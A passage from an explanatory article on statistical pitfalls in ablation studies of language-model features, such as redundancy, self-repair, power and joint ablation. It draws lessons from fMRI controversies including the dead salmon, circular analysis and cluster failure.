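| What the output depends on | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both | Set A to 1 | Set B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither unit (another route) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
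| A only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A or B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each cell shows the output when the input is 1 for the ablations and 0 for the last two columns. Single ablations give the same results when neither unit matters as when either is sufficient. Ablating both units distinguishes these cases, and so does switching one unit on when the input is 0. In a large dictionary, switching units on takes less compute than ablating pairs because it changes only one feature at a time. However, it misses both units when the output needs them together, a case that single ablations detect.

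The same ambiguity affects circuits. A circuit keeps some units and ablates the rest, and the circuits with only A, only B and both all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied, and swapping them doesn't change the network, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between them. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 rules out the circuit with only B, because the real network outputs 1 and that circuit predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate redundant pathways.

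*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* proves that redundancy can also make swapping and ablation give conflicting results. In its construction, swapping in any one component's value from another prompt reverses the decision, but ablating any one component moves the decision only halfway to the threshold, so someone who ran only ablations would call every component dispensable.

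### Self-repair

In a language model, later components can also make up for a missing one. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 factual prompts. It compared what each attention layer adds directly to the top token's logit with how much ablating the layer lowered that logit. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution, although it should have been at least as large, since ablation can also disrupt later layers.

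After an ablation, a later attention layer often increased its contribution, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, lowered it less. For middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, caused this kind of compensation, but the model in this study was trained without it.

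With 70% repair, a component that directly contributes 0.3 logits has a measured effect of 0.09, just under the minimum of 0.1 used in earlier examples. Detecting it takes about 11 times as many prompts as detecting the full 0.3, if the noise is the same. But McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers and left open whether the same happens with features.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on general text in several model families. Self-repair, in which the rest of the model compensates for the ablated head, was partial and varied a lot between prompts, but it sometimes exceeded what the ablation removed. On those prompts the ablation effect has the opposite sign, which lowers the average effect and widens its spread, both of which reduce the test's power.

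*Conditional Co-Ablation*, a more recent paper, measures how GPT-2 small compensates for removed attention heads when choosing the right name. Three heads normally write the name to the output, but removing all three reduces the logit difference between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads compensate, and their direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs reduces the difference by a further 0.57. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

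Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups switch on after damage. They varied the strength of the one or two neurons that carry most of a model's true-or-false judgement, and measured the contributions of 81 later neurons and other directions. For 68 of them, the contribution varied reliably and almost linearly with the strength of the main signal. In 52 cases it rose as the signal weakened. One such neuron in Gemma-2-9B normally contributed −2.1 to the right verdict, but +3.9 when they pushed the signal far enough the other way.

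On this account, the later neurons oppose the main signal all along, and weakening the signal reduces their opposition. The evidence covers one task and seven attention heads in GPT-2 small that follow the same pattern, so the account may not explain every case. Ablating a neuron that opposes the right answer raises that answer's logit, so a one-sided test for a drop will miss the effect.

Some circuits have no obvious backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had found for whether something is animate, then searched the remaining connections again. The second search found no strong, compact replacement, although a backup spread over many connections could still exist.

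### One concept spread over several features

Feature splitting can also hide an effect. Suppose removing a concept entirely would lower a logit by 0.3, but the SAE has split the concept among five features that each account for 0.06. Ablating the features one at a time would miss the effect, because none of them reaches the minimum of 0.1.

Sometimes the SAE splits a concept by context instead. Each feature then has the full effect of 0.3 but fires on only a fifth of the prompts, so its average effect over all prompts is again 0.06. The researcher can recover the full effect by averaging only over prompts where the feature fires, but this doesn't help when all five features fire together.

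*A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a related problem in which a specific feature takes over the role of a general one. Suppose an SAE has an "animal" feature and a "dog" feature with perpendicular directions, and the activation on the word "dog" contains one unit of each. If both fire, their strengths add up to 2. If the dog feature's direction instead combines the two, it can fire alone with strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ and reconstruct the activation equally well.

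The paper proves that for nested concepts like these, more absorption reduces the sparsity penalty without worsening the reconstruction. Training therefore favours absorption. The animal feature no longer fires on "dog", so ablating it there has exactly zero effect, even if the network relies on the fact that a dog is an animal.

### Single-token features in seven sets of SAEs

Much of the evidence on how far ablation results depend on the SAE comes from Cho and colleagues, who studied single-token features. Each of these features is tied to one word, so they can be matched across SAEs. For the ablations, they selected features whose direction was much closer to one word's embedding (the vector that represents the word at the model's input) than to any other word's.

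They ablated the controls, features of similar strength from the same SAE, at the same positions and measured the same word's logit. For each layer, they used a one-sided rank test of whether the single-token features did more damage than the controls, and then applied BH to all 208 layers. The 178 significant layers were very unevenly distributed:

| Model | SAE family | Significant layers | Median logit drop | Features whose word kept its rank |
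|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 0.0024 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 0.0050 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 0.0055 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 0.0030 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 0.0270 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 0.3744 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 0.0031 | 96% |

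The two Gemma-3-1B rows show the dependence on the SAE most clearly, because the network is the same but the number of significant layers doubles with a different family of SAEs. A finding that single-token features matter in a given layer therefore depends partly on the choice of SAE.

A significant result for a layer also doesn't mean that every feature in it matters. Suppose a layer has 100 single-token features and 500 controls. If ablating 20 of the features does more damage than every control, and the other 80 are no different from the controls, the rank test still gives a p-value of about 0.0008. Typical effects are tiny. In six of the seven rows, the median drop is less than a third of the 0.1-logit minimum, and usually far less.

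Cho and colleagues call the last column recovery, and describe LlamaScope features as locally redundant because the word's rank stays within twice its original value 96–98% of the time. They measure the rank by applying the model's output matrix directly to the edited activation, a technique known as the logit lens. The result shows that the rest of the activation still points towards the word. It isn't evidence of self-repair, because the measurement doesn't involve any later layers.

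A word's rank can also stay stable when the effect on the final output is large. Llama-3.1-8B has the highest recovery rate and also by far the largest logit drops. A word can lose 0.37 logits and keep its rank if its lead over the alternatives is large enough.

Cho and colleagues compared SAEs on the same model to find out why the families differ. Across 627 pairs of features matched by word, ablating the BatchTopK feature worsened the word's rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for GemmaScope. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest features, while GemmaScope uses a separate threshold for each one. When they compared the two kinds of rule at one layer, using SAEs of the same size, the threshold version had the larger effect (311 places against 200, p = 0.036). They conclude that the rule alone can't explain the difference between the families and that other parts of the training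 recipe are the remaining candidates.

The conflict may also depend on the output measure. At that layer, the average logit drop was about 0.04 for the threshold SAEs and between 0.04 and 0.15 for those that keep the strongest features, which is the reverse of the result for ranks. These averages aren't matched by word, so they aren't conclusive, but they weaken the evidence from the controlled comparison.

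As a stricter control, Cho and colleagues compared the single-token features with the other features closest to the same word's embedding. Ablating the single-token features did significantly more damage in eight of nine layers tested, which supports the main result. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, however, ablating the controls did 69% as much damage, so much of the effect there may come from removing anything that points towards the word.

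### The chance of detecting a real effect

Cho and colleagues attribute the weak result for Gemma-3-1B with GemmaScope to smaller effects, so the nonsignificant results in 17 layers are poor evidence that the features there don't matter. The last layer of Llama-3.1-8B is an even clearer case, because it contained only one single-token feature. An exact rank test comparing one feature with five controls can't give a p-value below 1/6, however large the feature's effect.

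Power depends on the average difference from the control where the feature fires ($\mu$), the standard deviation of that difference ($\sigma$), the number of prompts ($n$) and the firing rate ($r$). For a one-sided test with a cutoff of $z_c$ standard errors, it is approximately

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\mu\sqrt{nr}}{\sigma} - z_c\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a study tests 16,384 features on 10,000 independent prompts and BH reports 100 of them at 5%. The p-value cutoff is then about 0.0003, so $z_c \approx 3.43$. With $\sigma = 0.3$, the chance of detecting a feature is:

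| Average difference where it fires | Fires on 10% of prompts | Fires on 1% | Fires on 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 logits | 97% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 logits | over 99% | 46% | 0.9% |
| 0.2 logits | over 99% | over 99% | 9% |

The last column is rough, because ten active prompts are too few for a normal approximation. Still, a study of this size would almost always detect a 0.1-logit effect in a common feature and would almost never detect one in a rare feature, so its list of detected features would be biased towards common ones even if rare ones were just as important. Self-repair makes this worse. If it halves the effect of a feature that fires on 1% of prompts, from 0.1 to 0.05 logits, power falls from 46% to 4%.

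A confidence interval helps distinguish a small effect from an uninformative test. If the observed difference is zero across 100 active prompts, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.049 logits, which rules out a difference of 0.1. With ten active prompts, the bound is about 0.16, so a difference of 0.1 remains possible. Even with 100 prompts, the bound applies only to removing that feature alone, so the test would still miss a redundant feature.

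Before reporting that an effect is absent, researchers also need positive controls, because a code error or a badly chosen intervention, such as the gradient directions that had the wrong sign in Pythia-410M, can produce the same null result as a true absence. A positive control should be about as hard to detect as the effects in question. Detecting a feature that fires on every prompt and changes the logit by 2 doesn't show that the study could detect a 0.1-logit effect on 1% of prompts. To create a comparable control, researchers can remove only part of a strong feature's contribution, on a random subset of prompts, so that the effect has the size and frequency of interest. Repeating this with many known features gives a direct estimate of power.

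A study that claims to find no redundancy needs a positive control with known redundancy. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a good choice because researchers have documented them independently and single ablations mostly miss them.

### Ablating features together

A joint ablation can reveal effects that single ablations miss. If $d_A$, $d_B$ and $d_{AB}$ are the drops from removing A, B and both, their interaction is

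$$I_{AB} = d_{AB} - d_A - d_B$$

When either unit is sufficient and the input is 1, the interaction is $1 - 0 - 0 = 1$. When the output requires both units, the interaction is $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$, because adding the single effects counts the same damage twice. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) proves that interactions can arise among every pair and larger subset of components, so individual scores may not predict the effect of changing a whole set.

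*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) tests how much changing one attention head at a time can reveal about interactions between heads. In 171 of 185 cases, the mean squared difference between competing hypotheses was more than ten times as large when heads were changed jointly as when only one was changed. Experiments that change one head at a time are therefore unlikely to distinguish between the hypotheses.

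Testing all combinations is impractical. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs and 733 billion groups of three. Testing only pairs would miss some effects, because when three pathways are each sufficient, removing any two has no effect. Testing every pair also requires more data. Reporting a single pair at an FDR of 5% would require a p-value below $4 \times 10^{-10}$, which in a sign-flip test takes at least 32 prompts whose effects all have the same sign. If two features each fire on 1% of prompts independently, they fire together on only 0.01%, so finding 32 such prompts requires searching about 320,000. Redundant features probably fire together more often, which would reduce the number.

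*Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids testing every pair by starting from components already known to be important. It measures each candidate's ablation effect with those components present and again with them removed, then ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. This growth combines all the interactions between the candidate and the removed set, and the number of runs increases only linearly with the number of candidates. The method scored 0.94 at identifying the eight backup heads, compared with 0.60 for single ablation and 0.5 for chance.

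When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so general disruption doesn't explain the result. The method was much less accurate beyond this well-known example. Across 12 tests of four mechanisms, its rankings had an average correlation of only 0.12 with the directly measured repair (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). The method also needs a known starting set. If single ablations miss both members of a redundant pair, neither will be in that set.

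For SAE features, it is more practical to group them beforehand by similar directions, firing patterns or labels, and test each group once. This would reveal the concept split among five features, because removing all five lowers the logit by 0.3. The controls should be groups of the same size with similar firing rates and edit lengths. Large groups need particular care because removing them is more likely to push the network outside its normal range.

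A significant effect from ablating a group doesn't show which members matter. Ablating each half of the group separately can fail to find them, because two redundant features, A and B, may fall in different halves, and then neither ablation has an effect. Restoring one member at a time while the rest stay ablated avoids this problem, since restoring either A or B brings the behaviour back. If the output instead depends on both, restoring only one does nothing, but single ablations will already have found them.

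### A chip with a known mechanism

Even complete lesion data can be misleading. Jonas and Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), using a simulation of the chip from an early Atari games console, which engineers fully understand. They removed each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether it could still start three games. Removing 1,565 of them had no effect, removing 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing the other 385 stopped only one or two.

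The simulation was deterministic and covered every transistor, so there were no false discoveries about these three games. But the transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and different games happen to depend on different ones, so it would be wrong to call a transistor whose ablation stops only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor". Such a transistor would pass a specificity test that compared Donkey Kong with the other two games, but Jonas and Kording doubt that the pattern would generalise to more games.

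The 1,565 transistors whose loss had no effect may still be needed for later operations, because the simulation covered only the start of each game. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the chip ran a program that repeated a single arithmetic operation, because the damage would then relate to one known function. They also point out that neuroscientists rarely have behaviours that isolate one computation, and that in a brain, other regions can take over from a damaged one.

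## What brain imaging learned about testing many voxels

Neuroscientists can rarely switch off parts of a healthy human brain, so most of their evidence comes from recordings. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures the changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity, in a grid of small cubes called voxels. In a voxelwise analysis, the researcher predicts how the signal should rise and fall if a brain area responds to the task, fits this prediction to each voxel's recording, and tests whether the fitted effect is zero. A group study tests whether the average effect across people is zero. With voxels three millimetres wide, this takes roughly 50,000 tests, according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* notes that early studies commonly used an uncorrected cutoff of 0.001. About 50 of those 50,000 voxels would pass this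 cutoff by chance.

The arithmetic is the same as for a dictionary of features, but the two kinds of study differ in other ways:

| | Voxel study | Feature ablation study |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | Nearby voxels share signal and noise | Features have no spatial order, only similar directions or firing patterns |
| Evidence | The signal changes along with the task | The output changes after an intervention |
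| Independent unit | Usually a person | A prompt, template or document |
| Cost of more data | Hours of scanning per person | Computing time, except for rare features |
| Null data | Scans of people doing no task | Control ablations, or a randomised network |

### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon with MRI for the conference poster *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotions the people were feeling. Then they compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest.

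With an uncorrected cutoff of 0.001 and a minimum of three adjacent voxels, 16 of 8,064 voxels were significant, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. Controlling the FDR or the FWER instead left no significant voxels, even at a lenient level of 25%. This makes sense, because chance alone should put about eight voxels below 0.001, so roughly half of the 16 would be false positives even if the others were real. The analysis ignored the correlation between successive images, which may be why more voxels passed the cutoff than expected.

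All the major software packages at the time could correct for multiple tests, but many researchers didn't use this feature. In the full paper, Bennett and colleagues report that 60–75% of the fMRI studies they checked in five journals in 2008 had made the correction. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 posters had. A later review of 241 studies from 2007–2012, cited in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, found that 41% reported no formal correction.

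Some bloggers took the result as evidence that the fish was still thinking, according to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*. A more common mistake is to cite the salmon as proof that fMRI is unreliable, although the standard corrections removed every false positive. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, blame the paper's only figure, which shows the brain before correction, while the corrected result appears only in the text. The original data are lost, so they scanned another dead salmon, this time with a flashing checkerboard. They again found clusters before correction and none after it.

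Taylor and colleagues use the new scan to argue against hiding everything below the threshold. They keep significant areas fully coloured and outlined, and fade the others more where the evidence is weaker. In the salmon, this reveals a noisy pattern unrelated to the fish's anatomy. A cluster of noise occasionally survives correction, and the surrounding pattern would then help readers recognise it as noise.

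Their examples from living people are more persuasive. In one, the full map shows a response on the right side of the brain and a weaker one in the matching area on the left. The standard map shows only a single significant cluster on the right, which could suggest that only that side responds. In another dataset, they removed people one at a time from a group of 47. One removal reduced the number of significant clusters by 25% and another raised it by 18%, although the underlying maps hardly changed.

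Showing weak results doesn't control any error rate, and readers may see patterns in noise. These drawbacks are small because the significant results are still marked. A feature study can do the same by publishing the estimated effect and standard error for all 16,384 features alongside the list of discoveries. Readers could then see that a feature just below the cutoff is much like one just above it, and could apply a different minimum effect.

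### Circular analysis

The salmon showed how many voxels can pass by chance. Another dispute in the same year was about how large their effects appear to be. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, noticed that studies often reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality scores. Measurement noise should make such high values rare. If two quantities are perfectly correlated but the measurements have reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$, the expected correlation between the measurements is only

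$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

With reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, for example, this is 0.75.

Vul and colleagues asked researchers how they had calculated the correlations in more than 50 articles. More than half had correlated the score with every voxel, kept the voxels above a cutoff, and reported the average correlation of those voxels. This uses the same noise twice, first to choose the voxels and then to measure them.

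A simulation with no real effects shows how much this matters. Each of 16 simulated people has a random personality score and random activity in 50,000 independent voxels. A voxel passes if its one-sided p-value is below 0.001, which requires a correlation of at least 0.71 between activity and score. About 50 voxels will pass, with an average correlation of 0.75. A scatterplot of their activity against the scores would look like strong evidence, although every true correlation is zero.

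Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues described the general problem in 2009 and called it circular analysis, or double dipping. They reviewed 134 fMRI papers from five leading journals and found at least one circular analysis in 42% of them. The problem also arises in analyses that don't involve correlations. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of neurons that show no overall change after a manipulation. If the researcher groups them by their activity before the manipulation, activity seems to rise in the quiet neurons and fall in the active ones. Noise alone can produce this, because a neuron with an unusually low first measurement will tend to have a higher second one.

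The best-known rebuttal came from Matthew Lieberman, Elliot Berkman and Tor Wager. In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), they argued that a whole-brain regression is a valid single step for finding regions with reliable correlations, and that plotting the selected data afterwards only describes the result. This defends the test well, because the p-values are valid if the researcher corrects for the number of voxels, and examining the selected voxels afterwards doesn't change those p-values. But the argument doesn't justify using the reported correlation as an estimate of the true one.

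Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but thought that small samples and strict cutoffs were the main cause. The sample size does make a large difference. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3 in every voxel and the cutoff is again 0.001. The approximate results are:

| People scanned | Chance that a voxel passes | Average correlation among voxels that pass |
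|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 0.70 |
| 50 | 16% | 0.49 |
| 100 | 48% | 0.37 |
| 400 | over 99% | 0.30 |

With 20 people, a voxel can pass the threshold only if noise more than doubles its correlation, but with 400 people nearly every voxel passes, so selection has little effect. The two explanations are therefore compatible, because selection causes the inflation and low power makes it large.

In a later article replying to their critics, Vul and colleagues separated two accusations that their original paper had conflated, according to Discover's *The Voodoo Strikes Back*. They said circular estimates were common but less serious. A mistaken correction for multiple tests could make a finding entirely spurious, but they knew of only two papers that had made this mistake.

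Ablation doesn't protect against circular analysis. Suppose every feature in a dictionary has a true effect of 0.05 logits and each estimate has a standard error of 0.03. If a researcher keeps only the features whose estimates are at least 3.43 standard errors above zero, their estimates will average about 0.115, which is more than twice the true effect and above the 0.1 minimum used in earlier examples. FDR control wouldn't correct this overestimate, because no feature on the list is a false positive under the zero null.

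Estimating the selected effects again on new prompts removes this inflation. This is much easier in feature studies than in brain imaging, because testing 100 features on 10,000 more prompts is usually a small job, while scanning another 400 people is a major project.

New prompts don't remove every kind of selection. Fiedler (2011) pointed out that researchers also select stimuli, tasks and outcome measures that give large effects, and that this happens well beyond neuroscience. Someone who tries several output measures and keeps the most favourable one can get an unbiased estimate for that measure from new data, but that estimate would still be misleading as a description of how much the feature matters in general.

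Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, uses "circular" for a different mistake, presenting a consequence of known facts as a new discovery. Rubinov estimates that this mistake affected more than three thousand studies over a decade, and recommends testing each proposed discovery against a model that includes the known facts. For features, those facts would include firing rate and edit length. A finding that grammatical features matter more than others should still hold when they are compared with features matched on both.

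### When clusters are too easy to find

Testing voxels one at a time wastes information, because real brain activity usually covers many adjacent voxels. Cluster inference tests groups of adjacent voxels instead. The researcher keeps all voxels with p-values below a first cutoff, called the cluster-defining threshold, and joins adjacent ones into clusters. A cluster is significant if it is larger than the clusters noise would normally produce. The software usually calculated the required size from a mathematical model of how smooth the noise is.

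Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, tested the whole procedure on real brain scans. They analysed scans of 396 healthy people at rest as if the people had been doing tasks with made-up timings. They drew random groups of 20 or 40 people and ran 1.92 million group analyses using the three main software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. No group should have shown a consistent response to a task that didn't exist, so every significant result counted as a false positive.

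For a nominal FWER of 5%, the main results were:

| Method | Share of analyses with a false positive |
|---|---|
| Voxelwise correction | At or below 5%, often well below |
| Clusters, first cutoff 0.01 | Up to 60% |
| Clusters, first cutoff 0.001 | Much closer to 5%, but often above it |
| Ad hoc rule: 0.001 and about ten adjacent voxels | 50–90% for all but one of the tools |

The ad hoc rule had no stated error rate, but researchers often used it as if it were a correction.

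The main cause was the model's assumption that the correlation in noise between two voxels falls off quickly with distance, like a bell curve. In the real scans, the correlation had a much longer tail, so noise formed large clusters more often than the model predicted. The effect was worst at the lenient first cutoff, which produces large clusters. The model also assumed that the noise was equally smooth across the brain, but its smoothness varied.

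The journal version, *Cluster failure* (2016), used more data and reported error rates of up to 70%. It seemed to call some 40,000 fMRI studies into question, and newspapers reported that a software bug could invalidate years of brain research. AFNI did have a bug, but fixing it lowered the false positive rate only from 31.0% to 27.1% in one comparison, and from 11.5% to 8.6% with the stricter first cutoff.

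In 2017, *Controversy in statistical analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging data*, by Brown and Behrmann, introduced an exchange of letters about the paper. Robert Cox and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, objected to the focus on the worst case. Most of the error rates were 20–40% with a first cutoff of 0.01 and 5–15% with 0.001. In their reply, Eklund and colleagues traced the 70% error rate to one combination of data and settings, and agreed that highlighting it had given too pessimistic a view.

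The figure of 40,000 was simply the approximate number of fMRI papers in existence. In the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols replaced it with a rough estimate based on published surveys:

$$40{,}000 \times 0.80 \times 0.59 \times 0.79 \times 0.24 \approx 3{,}600$$

The estimate multiplies the shares of papers that contain original data, correct for multiple tests, use cluster inference, and set a first cutoff of 0.01 or higher. The same calculation gives about 13,000 papers with no correction, a larger problem that had received much less attention. The journal first declined to print a correction and then agreed. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) later estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 papers were affected.

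Guillaume Flandin and Karl Friston, in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, replied that cluster inference fails only with a lenient first cutoff, and that this was already well known. They were right that the first cutoff matters most, but Nichols describes the error rates as almost always above 5% even at the stricter cutoff of 0.001, so "only" is too strong. Even if the failure was well known, thousands of papers had used the lenient cutoff.

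None of this shows that the affected findings are false. In another of the 2017 letters, Daniel Kessler and colleagues reanalysed real task data with a permutation method that controls the FDR over clusters. Nearly all the clusters that the old method had found with a first cutoff of 0.001 remained significant. With a first cutoff of 0.01, only those with corrected p-values below about 0.00001 reliably did. Eklund and colleagues warned that the 0.00001 figure may not apply to studies with other scanners, software or sample sizes.

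### Permutation tests and their own failure

Permutation tests don't require a model of the noise's shape. To compare two groups, the researcher reassigns people to the groups at random, records the largest cluster, and repeats this many times. A cluster in the original data counts as significant if it is larger than 95% of those maxima. Each person's image stays intact, so the reassigned data keep the long-range correlations that the model had missed. In Eklund and colleagues' two-group comparisons, permutation tests gave error rates close to 5%. All three packages now support such tests.

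Permutation was less reliable for testing whether one group's average response is zero. This test randomly flips the signs of whole images and, like the sign-flip test for features, requires errors to be symmetric around zero. Cox and colleagues pointed out that its error rate reached 40% in some cases. Eklund and colleagues later traced the problem to artefacts, particularly around a large vein at the top of the brain. The signal there happened to follow some of the made-up task timings in many people, so it looked like a shared response. Switching to two-sided tests or adjusting for outliers didn't solve the problem in every dataset. Error rates returned to about 5% when they removed the artefacts and used a two-sided test, though one dataset also needed a cleaning tool retrained on its own scans.

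Ablation studies can have the same problem. If removing any feature does some damage by changing the activation's length, every prompt contributes an error in the same direction, and the error will look like a real effect in a sign-flipping test. In the brain scans, comparing two groups cancelled the vein artefact because both groups had it. Comparing a feature's ablation with a matched control likewise cancels the damage common to both.

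A wrong noise model does more harm at strict cutoffs. In the 2018 tests of one parametric method, lowering the nominal error rate from 5% to 1% should have removed 80% of the false positives. It removed only 31%, because the model was least accurate in the extreme tail. Feature studies rely on that tail even more, since a Bonferroni correction for 16,384 features requires p-values below about 0.000003.

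Cluster size has no direct counterpart for features. A method could look for unusually large groups of similar significant features, but it would need to model how errors are correlated within groups, which is the step that went wrong in fMRI.

Feature studies can adopt the practice of running the whole analysis on data where every discovery is false. A simple version replaces the tested features with size-matched directions and compares them with other directions drawn in the same way. The researcher then applies the usual screening, tests and FDR correction, and counts how often the analysis yields any discovery. With 1,000 repetitions, a procedure with a true error rate of 5% should yield at least one discovery in roughly 3.7% to 6.3% of them. This check can detect skewed errors that sign-flipped copies of the results would hide.

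Eklund and colleagues relied on scans of hundreds of volunteers that other laboratories had shared. Null systems for networks are much easier to obtain and come in more kinds. Besides fully random weights, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests resetting one block of the network, rotating a representation at random, or using a partly trained checkpoint. Resetting one block tests whether a finding depends on what that block learned.

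### One dataset and seventy teams

Even with valid error rates, researchers still have many choices about how to analyse the data. *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, measured how much these choices matter. They gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people doing a gambling task, and nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. Each team had up to 100 days to analyse the data in its usual way, correct for multiple comparisons across the whole brain, and answer yes or no to each hypothesis.

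No two teams used the same analysis. For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant result, compared with 6% for three others and 21–37% for the remaining five. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50%. Even for the least supported hypotheses, four teams found a significant result, so a researcher who wanted one could have found a realistic analysis that produced it.

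Smoother statistical maps were more likely to give significant results. The choice of software and correction method also seemed to matter, but the evidence was inconsistent. Some differences were errors. For two hypotheses, seven teams had maps that were negatively correlated with most of the others, and four of those teams used models that didn't properly separate the response to gains from the general response to the task.

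Researchers also greatly overestimated how many teams would report positive results. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues set up markets in which researchers bet on the share of teams that would report each effect. The average prediction was 60% among those who had analysed the data and 69% among the others, while the true average was about 28%.

Taylor and colleagues think most readers have drawn the wrong conclusion from this study. The significant areas hardly overlapped between teams, but the full maps were much more alike. Most of the nine maps they examined for one hypothesis showed a similar pattern with different strengths. A fixed cutoff made those differences in strength look like disagreement about where the activity was.

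This explains a lot of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. The average correlation between two teams' full maps was only 0.18 to 0.52, depending on the hypothesis, though it reached 0.85 within the largest group of similar maps. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied one cutoff and one definition of each region to every team's map, the yes-or-no answers still varied about as much, so different correction rules weren't the main cause. The maps themselves differed in strength, which is a real disagreement if the claim concerns the size of an effect.

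Ablation studies allow at least as much freedom in analysis. Four replacement values, three output measures, two kinds of control and three SAEs give 72 possible analyses of one feature. In the circuit search by Méloux and colleagues, the circuits found under two settings shared only three connections, which suggests that such choices can matter just as much in networks. But one program can run all 72 analyses without separate teams, so a study could report how many of them each feature passes.

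Combining the analyses into one number is harder because they all use the same prompts, so their errors are correlated. If ten analyses have equal variances and pairwise correlations of 0.8, averaging them reduces the standard error by only 9%. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* develops tests for this situation and applies them to the maps of 55 of the teams. The tests assume that every analysis is correct, but some teams' analyses weren't. For features, averaging also makes sense only across choices that leave the estimand unchanged, such as different draws of the controls. Zero and mean ablation measure different quantities, so their results belong in separate columns.

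### The cost of strict correction

These disputes pushed the field towards stricter tests. Lieberman and William Cunningham argued in 2009 that researchers had become so worried about false positives that they were missing real effects, especially the weaker ones in studies of emotion and complex thought. Missed effects also distort later meta-analyses, which can only combine what researchers report. They recommended an uncorrected cutoff of 0.005 with at least ten adjacent voxels, and expected replication to remove the false positives.

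Their concern about power is justified. A real effect that averages 3.6 standard errors above zero passes a one-sided cutoff of 0.005 about 85% of the time, but only about 12% of the time with a Bonferroni correction for 50,000 voxels. The recommended rule is much harder to defend. Bennett and colleagues cite simulations by Vul's group in which applying the rule to pure noise produced significant clusters almost every time. Replication could correct these errors only if researchers regularly repeated each other's studies and published the failures.

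The trade-off is less severe for features. Four times as many prompts would double the average effect to 7.2 standard errors, so it would pass the strict correction more than 99% of the time. Few fMRI studies can scan four times as many people. The argument is still relevant for features that fire rarely, and for a first search whose candidates will all be tested again.

### Bounding the true effects in any chosen set

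All-resolutions inference gives a minimum number of truly active voxels in any set. The researcher can choose the set after seeing the results, and can examine as many as they like. Jonathan Rosenblatt, Jelle Goeman and colleagues introduced the method for brain imaging in 2018, partly because cluster inference supports only a weak claim. A significant cluster shows only that at least one of its voxels is active, which isn't very informative if the cluster contains 5,000.

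The simplest version follows from an inequality that R. J. Simes published in 1986. Suppose there are $m$ tests and the p-values of the true nulls are independent or positively dependent. Then, with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, the following holds for every whole number $u$ at once: fewer than $u$ true nulls have p-values at or below $u\alpha/m$. If a set $S$ contains more p-values below this limit than $u-1$, the extra ones must belong to real effects. So

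$$\text{real effects in } S \;\ge\; \max_{u \ge 1}\Big(\#\{i \in S : p_i \le u\alpha/m\} - u + 1\Big)$$

The choice of $S$ can't invalidate the result, because the statement about true nulls doesn't depend on $S$.

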